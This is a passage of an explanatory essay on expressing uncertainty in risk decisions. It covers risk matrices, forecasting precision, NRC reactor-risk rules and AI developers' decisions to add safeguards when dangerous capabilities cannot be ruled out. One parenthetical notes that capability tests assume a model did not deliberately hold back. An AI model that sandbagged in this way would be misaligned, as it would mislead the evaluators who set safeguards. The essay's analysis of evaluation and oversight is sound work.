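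Sutherland and colleagues leave how to show uncertainty on a matrix to future research, so their trials did not test the four-cell bar suggested earlier for the AI agent. Their results suggest that readers might misunderstand the bar because its four cells look equal. Category 4 contains 11 of the 15.9 percentage points in the agent's range, while category 1 contains only 0.1. Printing the percentages along the axis might help, since the second trial found some evidence that people read a matrix better when the details are on its axes instead of in a separate key.

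### Paying to cross a colour boundary

Many organisations colour the cells of a risk matrix, often from green to red. After its flood trials, the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge ran two randomised studies of colour. The researchers expected people to value a risk reduction more if it moved the risk into a different colour. They tested this by asking participants to choose between options and to say how much they would pay.

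The results supported the prediction, although the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The effect appeared only, or more strongly, among people who were good with numbers. This is a problem for companies, because the people who use risk matrices at work are probably better with numbers than the general public. The researchers advise designers to consider leaving out colour if they want to inform people without influencing them.

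Suppose a company's matrix changes from yellow to orange at 5 percent. One measure would lower the upper end of the agent's range from 16 to 6 percent, and another would lower the upper end for a different hazard from 5.5 to 4.5 percent. If either harm would cause a loss of 100 units, the first measure reduces the largest expected loss by 10 units and the second by only 1, but only the second moves the upper end from orange to yellow. Managers can notice this mismatch only if they see the percentages. Replacing a mark with a coloured bar might not solve the problem, because people might spend too much to remove the last bit of orange.

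### What rounding does to forecasts

A category loses information only if assessors can tell 6 percent from 16 percent. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether forecasters can make such distinctions, using a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

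The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category it fell into and calculated how much worse the scores became. They repeated this for several sets of categories:

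| Categories | All forecasters | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, from the US intelligence scale | 0.7% worse | 0.8% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 3.3% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three, as in low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two, as in likely and unlikely | 31.4% worse | 48.6% worse | 562% worse |

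(Superforecasters here are the top 2 percent of performers each year.)

The first row gives some support to the risk matrix, since forecasters as a whole lost less than 1 percent of their accuracy with seven well-chosen categories. Where the boundaries fall also matters a great deal. The first two rows both have seven categories, but superforecasters lost far more accuracy with the second set. The lowest category on the intelligence scale ends at 5 percent, while the lowest of the equal categories ends at about 14 percent. The UK scale also has narrow categories at the bottom, which counts in its favour.

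The largest figures in the table overstate the typical loss from rounding, because a few questions can dominate an average of percentage changes. For example, a forecast of 2 percent for an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25 percent, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. The superforecasters' median loss with two categories was 142 percent, about a quarter of the average but still large.

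The results for low probabilities matter most for the AI agent. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at forecasts between 0 and 14 percent, which covers most of the agent's range. Rounding these to about 7 percent made the average score for all forecasters 3.4 percent worse but improved the median score by 0.5 percent. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. But superforecasters lost 86 percent of their accuracy on average under the Brier score. Fine distinctions between small probabilities can therefore be informative, but a company should not assume that its own assessors can make them.

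Some of this ability can be taught. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training in probability. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many equal categories each person's forecasts could be divided into before adding more stopped improving accuracy. The average superforecaster's number was 11.3. Training was associated with about two-thirds of an additional category, after adjusting for differences in skill, effort and teamwork. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

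A less accurate probability does not always lead to a worse decision. Suppose a hazard has a yearly probability of 5.1 percent, based on good records, which puts it in category 4 on the UK scale, and the costs are the same as for the agent. A manager who sees only the category might assume its midpoint, 15 percent, and buy the safeguards. That is still the right choice, because every probability in category 4 is above the decision threshold of 4.4 percent. If the safeguards cost 9 units instead of 4, the threshold would be 10 percent, which is inside the category. The manager would still buy them, for an expected loss of 9.5 units instead of 5.1 without them. The loss from seeing only the category therefore depends on whether the threshold falls inside it.

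The rounding test cannot show whether a range would do better than a category, because it treats every category as equivalent to its midpoint. The same method would treat both "0.1 to 16 percent" and "7 to 9 percent" as about 8 percent, so it does not measure any benefit of telling the reader how much is unknown.

The results can even be used to argue against reporting only a range. The volunteers' numbers contained information that broad categories lost, although many foreign policy analysts had argued that world politics is too complex for exact probabilities. An assessor who reports a range but refuses to give a best estimate may also be withholding useful information. The agent's assessors could answer this objection by adding a best estimate to the range and explaining how they chose it. However, the objection is weaker for them than for the volunteers because nobody has checked their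 forecasts of similar events.

### Words and numbers in military decisions

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Many officials still avoid numbers, partly because they fear that a precise figure will make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks.

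Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 national security officials enrolled in advanced military education. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel or lieutenant colonel. In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces. Some read probabilities in words, such as "likely", while others read numbers, such as "65 percent". They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

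| Participants | Proposals | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10, not statistically significant |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | All three | −0.45 |

In the second group of officials, average support for waiting also rose from 3.14 to 4.11 when the probabilities were given as numbers. Both changes in that group were about half a standard deviation.

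Numbers did not consistently increase support for any of the proposals, which is good evidence against the fear that they make people reckless. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is narrower. The first group read each of the three proposals in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Of these nine combinations, only the neutral hostage rescue produced a statistically significant change, and the second group read that same version. The online participants became more cautious about all three proposals, so the effect is probably not limited to hostage rescues, but the officials' results alone do not show this.

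Numbers may have changed what people believed as well as how they felt about the uncertainty. Someone who reads "likely" may imagine a 75 percent chance, so "65 percent" is lower than they would have assumed. But this cannot easily explain the whole effect. The pessimistic hostage scenario described the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location as either an "even chance" or "50 percent". These should mean the same thing, yet the online participants were still less willing to act when they saw numbers.

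The participants' choices changed, but nobody can say whether they improved, because the proposals were fictional and had no outcomes to judge the choices against. The researchers also point out that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. Participants who saw numbers felt slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Extending the result to ranges would be guesswork. A range gives readers more information than a single number, but it also lets them choose which number to remember. If officials read that there was a 50 to 80 percent chance that the hostages were at the location, the lower figure might make them more cautious, but supporters of the rescue could quote only the upper figure.

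### When people have to write the numbers

In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities themselves for 35 questions about foreign policy and national security. Thirty were questions with a factual answer, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer with percentages or with one of seven phrases. Together, the first group of officials and 1,561 people online gave 61,901 estimates.

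Numbers made readers more careful, but people who answered in numbers were more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were least accurate. Before the test, the researchers had suggested that this might happen because someone who feels nearly sure may start from 100 percent and come down only to 95, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80 percent.

This matters for any company that wants its assessors to replace categories with ranges. An overconfident assessor could give too narrow a range, which would lead the reader to conclude that the evidence was good. The experiment did not ask anyone for a range, so it cannot show how common this would be. A company could check by asking its assessors for ranges on questions with known answers and counting how often the true value falls outside them.

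Training also seems to reduce overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training reduced it significantly. Yet most national security organisations, according to the same paper, do not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct such biases.

Writers and readers can also have trouble with a separate rating of the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. A company that rates its knowledge as "weak" should therefore print the criteria next to the rating.

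### From the experiments to a new AI hazard

The tasks in these experiments concerned floods, foreign policy and military operations, not AI hazards. The results may also differ for professional risk managers. In the first flood trial, the format of the matrix made no significant difference to people who had used one before, although there may have been too few of them to detect a small effect.

The two settings differ more in how soon feedback arrives. The tournament forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and the researchers could then score them. The company with the AI agent would need far longer to test its assessors' estimates against the agent's record. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly probability of serious harm at 1.3 percent and another puts it at 8 percent. Their probabilities for a year without harm are 98.7 and 92 percent, so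 one such year hardly helps to decide between them. Over 40 independent years, the probabilities of seeing no harm would be 59 and 4 percent. A company with one agent would need four decades to collect that evidence, and the agent would have changed long before then.

Assessors could get much quicker feedback on the separate steps towards harm. Before the proposed test of the access controls, each assessor could give a range for how many of the 100 attempts would succeed. They could also predict the results of drills in which staff try to contain a simulated fault. After a few dozen predictions, the company would know which assessors give ranges that are too narrow. A good record on these steps would not prove that an assessor can judge the whole chain, especially the chance that the agent attempts harm at all, but it would be better than no record.

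An experiment on ranges could use the same agent. Researchers would randomly divide managers into three groups and tell the first that the yearly probability of harm is 8 percent, the second that it is 7 to 9 percent, and the third that it is 0.1 to 16 percent, so that the midpoint is about the same for each. Every manager would then choose whether to buy the safeguards, go without them or pay for the test of the access controls first. If only the third group paid for the test, that would be evidence that managers respond to the width of a range. If both groups with ranges paid for it equally often, they might just be reacting to seeing two numbers. If all three groups made the same choices but the third trusted the assessors less, the wide range would have shown managers how little the assessors knew without changing their choices.

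Measuring whether the choices are better is harder. Researchers could invent hundreds of agents with known probabilities of harm and add up each group's losses, but they would first have to choose how those probabilities are distributed. The earlier calculations showed that managers who always bought the safeguards would do better under an even distribution, and those who never bought them would do better under a log-uniform one. The researchers' choice of distribution would therefore determine the result, and nobody knows the true distribution for a new hazard.

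They could avoid this by counting only choices that are wrong at every probability in the range, such as going without the safeguards when the range is 6 to 16 percent. A format that led managers to make fewer of these mistakes would have improved their decisions, and nobody would need to know the true probability to tell.

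## How AI developers and nuclear regulators have acted on wide uncertainty

To change an American nuclear plant, for example by testing some valves less often, its owner has to show that the change adds very little risk. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. The result is a probability distribution, often a wide one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks at the whole distribution but mainly compares its mean with numerical limits.

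AI developers have had no such distribution for their most serious hazards. In several recent decisions, they instead asked whether they could rule out a dangerous capability, and added safeguards when they could not.

### Limits on the mean

The NRC's guide *RG 1.174*, last revised in 2018, gives limits for increases in core damage frequency, which is how often an accident would severely damage a reactor's fuel. This frequency is stated per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

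| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How NRC treats the change |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material. A change has to satisfy both sets.

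*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains that the NRC uses means because its safety goals refer to them and because a mean reflects the whole distribution, including the unlikely high values. In typical reactor assessments, the mean lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles, so it is more cautious than the median.

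An invented example shows how this works. Suppose three analyses of the same change agree that the median increase is 2 per million reactor-years, but differ in how uncertain they are. If each distribution is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the results per million reactor-years are:

| Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Mean compared with the upper limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
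| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | Below |
| 2 | 20 | 5.3 | Below |
| 2 | 60 | 17 | Above |

The third analysis fails only because it is more uncertain. A plant owner therefore can't avoid the effect of uncertainty by reporting the mean, as long as the distribution reflects the actual uncertainty. A rule based on the upper end of the range would be stricter and would also have stopped the second change.

NRC's reviewers look at the upper end of the distribution. Drouin and colleagues divide applications into four groups: those with a mean at least about ten times below the limit, those within a factor of ten below it, those close to it on either side, and those clearly above it. If the mean puts an application in the second group but the 95th percentile would put it in the third, reviewers keep it in the second. If the mean is close to the limit, they may examine the distribution in more detail. They would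 also probably audit the owner's calculations, and they expect extra measures to offset the risk. The width of the distribution can therefore change how much evidence NRC demands, even when it does not change the group.

Multiplying mean probabilities can understate the mean probability of both parts failing when the estimates come from the same data. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves side by side, where the system fails only if both stay shut. Each has a mean failure probability of 0.15 percent. Squaring that gives about 2.3 in a million, but the correct mean is 6 in a million, because analysts estimated both failure rates from the same records. If the records make one valve look too reliable, they do the same for the other. This problem arose earlier, when a simulation drew the probabilities of the AI agent's three steps separately and made high results look rare.

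### What the mean leaves out

A distribution built from failure rates covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the model. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) describes two computer programs that predict how a reactor core melts. Both match the available data, but they differ on basic questions such as how far solid debris can block a channel, and averaging over failure rates does not show which program is right.

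For this kind of uncertainty, the NRC requires a plant owner to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. An alternative counts as reasonable if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the model's assumption. This limit keeps the task manageable but leaves out ideas that few experts have taken seriously yet.

The AI agent would fail this test, because its mean probability of harm was above or below the decision threshold depending on how the analyst weighted the values in the range. A regulator who asked the company for the mean would be letting the company choose which one to report.

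NRC's guidance for such cases is to change the proposal instead of the estimate. An owner can add protective measures, monitor the equipment more closely, or redesign the change so that the main uncertainties no longer affect the decision. The company could do the same by removing its agent's access to payments. That would eliminate the hazard of wrong payments by that route, whether its probability had been 0.1 percent or 8 percent. The agent would be less useful, but the company would no longer have to settle a dispute about the probability without the evidence to do so.

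Some hazards are missing from the model. The NRC accepts that the contribution of such hazards, such as the influence of a plant's management and organisation, is difficult or impossible to measure. The course mentions the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid severely corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. In some cases of boric acid corrosion, engineers had greatly underestimated the rate because they were wrong about the conditions around the leak.

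If analysts know about a hazard but have not modelled it, the owner may use a bounding analysis to show that even the worst credible outcome would have a negligible effect on the result. NRC thus accepts an upper bound as a reason to leave a hazard out, although it uses mean values for the hazards that are included.

Comparing a cautious estimate of one risk with a realistic estimate of another can mislead. According to Drouin and colleagues, fire analysts sometimes assume that certain safety systems will not work, to avoid tracing all their cables. The resulting fire risk may look larger than other risks that they modelled realistically. A company would make the same mistake if it dealt with the agent before a server fault only because it had listed the agent at 16 percent, the top of its range, and the fault at 12 percent, its mean.

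Nobody can calculate a bound for an unforeseen failure, so NRC relies on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that do not all fail for the same reason. An owner must show that a change does not seriously weaken any layer, and can't justify the change with a favourable risk calculation alone. NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", as opposed to "risk-based", which would mean deciding on the numbers alone.

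The NRC already receives probability ranges, and they affect the mean, the depth of the review and the extra measures. It would look less favorably on a plant owner who supplied only a best guess. But this system depends on decades of records about pumps and valves, and on engineers who know how the plant works because they designed it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet in specified situations. Developers of advanced AI have trouble with both. They have little historical data for estimating probabilities, and they can't prove by inspecting a model's design that it will never behave in a certain way, because they don't design its internal workings piece by piece.

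### Three decisions to act without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model's abilities required these safeguards, though it had not determined that they definitely did.

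OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) rates the system as High for biological and chemical risk, which brings additional safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High, and described the rating as a precaution.

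The third case was more disruptive. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the level above High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

These decisions resemble a rule of acting when the upper end of a range is above a threshold. Suppose that a developer's tests are compatible with several levels of ability, from modest to dangerous. A developer that acts unless it can rule out danger will act when the highest of these levels is above its threshold, even if the others are far below, whereas one that waits for proof will act only when even the lowest level is above the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published no interval or probability with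 these decisions, so the upper bound is an interpretation of what they did.

The AI agent's range includes the decision threshold, so the first policy would leave it without safeguards and the second would require buying them. The second policy resembles the worst-case rule described earlier but is simpler, because it compares the upper figure with a fixed threshold instead of weighing the costs each time.

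Under the "cannot rule out" rule, an untested model would need all the safeguards, so a developer has no reason to avoid tests. The upper bounds discussed earlier for the EU AI Act have the same effect.

The rule is also easier to defend when the precaution is small compared with the possible harm. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI could still release ChatGPT agent, so neither had to give up the product because of a danger that might not exist. OpenAI gave up more when it paused work on Astra. A developer that had to cancel every model whose dangers it could not rule out might soon have nothing to release, and would be under great pressure to decide that it had ruled them out.

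### How much evidence rules something out?

Walley's upper probability that an AI model will succeed at a dangerous task on its next attempt never reaches zero, however many times the model has failed. "Ruled out" must therefore mean that this probability is small enough to ignore, and someone has to set the threshold.

That choice can decide the outcome. After 500 failures, the upper probability is 0.4 percent with *s* = 2. A developer that ignores anything below 1 percent would say it had ruled out the capability, while one that ignores only what is below 0.1 percent would say it had not. Both would be reporting the same tests accurately. (The calculation also assumes that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, and that the model did not hold back.)

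NRC deals with a similar temptation by allowing itself more discretion than it allows plant owners. It describes the boundaries between its regions as deliberately blurry, so that its staff can approve a change slightly over a limit if there are good reasons. Some owners may approve certain changes themselves, and for them the limit is firm. If the calculated risk is above it, the owner can't declare the guideline met, but may send NRC more information and ask for a review. Anthropic and OpenAI apply thresholds they wrote themselves to models they want to release, so their position is closer to the owner's than to NRC's. It would make sense for them to fix in advance what counts as ruling something out, and to leave any exceptions to someone else.

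A published range would probably not have changed the first step in any of the three cases. If OpenAI had put the chance that Astra was at the Critical level between 5 and 60 percent, or between 40 and 60 percent, it still could not have ruled out Critical capability.

The next step might have depended on the range. With a range of 5 to 60 percent, further testing could quickly have shown that the pause was unnecessary, so it would have made sense to test before building expensive permanent restrictions. With 40 to 60 percent, OpenAI would have had good reason to start building them immediately. The words "cannot rule out" fit both ranges, as well as a 1 percent chance, so customers and regulators who read them cannot tell which is meant.

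### A threshold that Anthropic said Mythos 5 had not crossed

AI developers may not always follow the upper end of the range by treating a threshold as crossed when they are seriously unsure. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, even though *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

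These two findings are compatible, because a model can help experts work faster on existing weapons without enabling anyone to create a new kind. But the finding about the threshold could mean two things. Anthropic may have concluded that the model was below the threshold even on the most pessimistic reasonable reading of the evidence, which would fit the earlier decision about Claude Opus 4. Or it may have concluded that the model was below the threshold on its best estimate, but above it on a pessimistic reading, which would be closer to how NRC uses mean values.

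Here a stated range could have changed the action. Suppose a developer scores a model's ability from 0 to 100 and sets its threshold at 70. If the best estimate is 55 and the range is 45 to 65, the whole range is below the threshold, so the developer would leave its safeguards as they are whether it acts on its best estimate or on whatever it can't rule out. If the range is 30 to 80, a developer that acts on its best estimate would still leave them as they are, but one that acts on whatever it can't rule out would strengthen them. The words "not crossed" fit the narrower range, but with the wider range they leave out the possibility that the model is above the threshold.

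Ratings in words have the same problem. Between two system cards in 2026, Anthropic raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low". Readers can learn from this that Anthropic thought the risk had increased, which is useful, but they can't learn by how much. As on the UK scale, a move of one category can reflect a tiny or an enormous change in probability.

A developer might also raise its rating from "very low" to "low" because it understands its models less well than before, even though its best estimate of the risk is unchanged. A reader would respond differently to this than to a rise in the best estimate, since better tests could reverse a change caused by weaker evidence but might only confirm an increase in the risk itself. Stating a range for each model would distinguish the two. If the range went from 0.01–0.1 percent to 0.01–1 percent, the reader would see that the low end had not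 moved and that the developer had less reason to be reassured.

Such a range could have changed what Anthropic did only if the company had decided in advance to act differently at different ratings. If "low" and "very low" call for the same safeguards, the change in wording has no direct effect, and neither would a change from one range to the other.

### Two published ranges

Evaluators have published some wide numerical ranges for what AI models can do or how much they help people, but not for how likely harm is. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026, METR gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

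This spread did not change METR's judgement about automated research. The NRC wants a similar result when a plant owner tries alternative assumptions, because if a conclusion holds for every figure, no one needs to find out which figure is correct. If METR had published only the 71-hour figure, its judgement would have been the same, but readers would have had far too much confidence in the measurement.

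The range would matter to a company with a fixed cutoff. Suppose a company requires human approval of an agent's actions once the agent's time horizon reaches 40 hours, about a working week. The figure of 11.3 hours would not trigger the requirement, but the other two would. If the company saw only the first figure, it would leave the agent unsupervised, even though the full range shows that supervision might be needed.

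A time horizon, like a score on hacking puzzles, is evidence about only some of the steps that lead to harm, so even a precise one would leave the probability of harm uncertain.

The other range comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from AI. The estimated uplift was 1.4, meaning that novices with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

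Anthropic and OpenAI did not have this result when they made their decisions in 2025. Whether it would have changed them depends on what "significant" or "meaningful" help is, and their thresholds for biological weapons gave no number for that. The choice of number makes all the difference:

| Threshold for significant help | Act if the best estimate reaches it | Act unless the range rules it out |
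|---|---|---|
| Any increase | Act | Act |
| Success twice as likely | Do not act | Act |
| Success five times as likely | Do not act | Do not act |

In the middle row, a developer would add safeguards if it considered the whole range, but not if it considered only the estimate of 1.4. In the other two rows, considering the range would not change the decision. Without a numerical threshold, supporters of more safeguards could cite 2.62 and opponents could cite 0.74, so the trial would not resolve their disagreement.

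An uplift is also a multiplier, so its effect on the risk depends on how high the risk is without AI. If the yearly chance of a successful attack by novices without AI were one in a million, an uplift of 0.74 to 2.62 would make it 0.74 to 2.62 in a million. If it were one in a thousand, the same uplift would make it 0.74 to 2.62 in a thousand. Both calculations rest on two assumptions for which nobody has good figures: that the uplift in the laboratory tasks applies to the whole attack, and that AI does not lead more people to try.

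The trial tested models from mid-2025, which seriously limits its use a year later. A developer that relied on it to rule out a fivefold uplift from Mythos 5 would be making the same mistake as a company that treated its old agent's clean record as evidence about a new version with new abilities.
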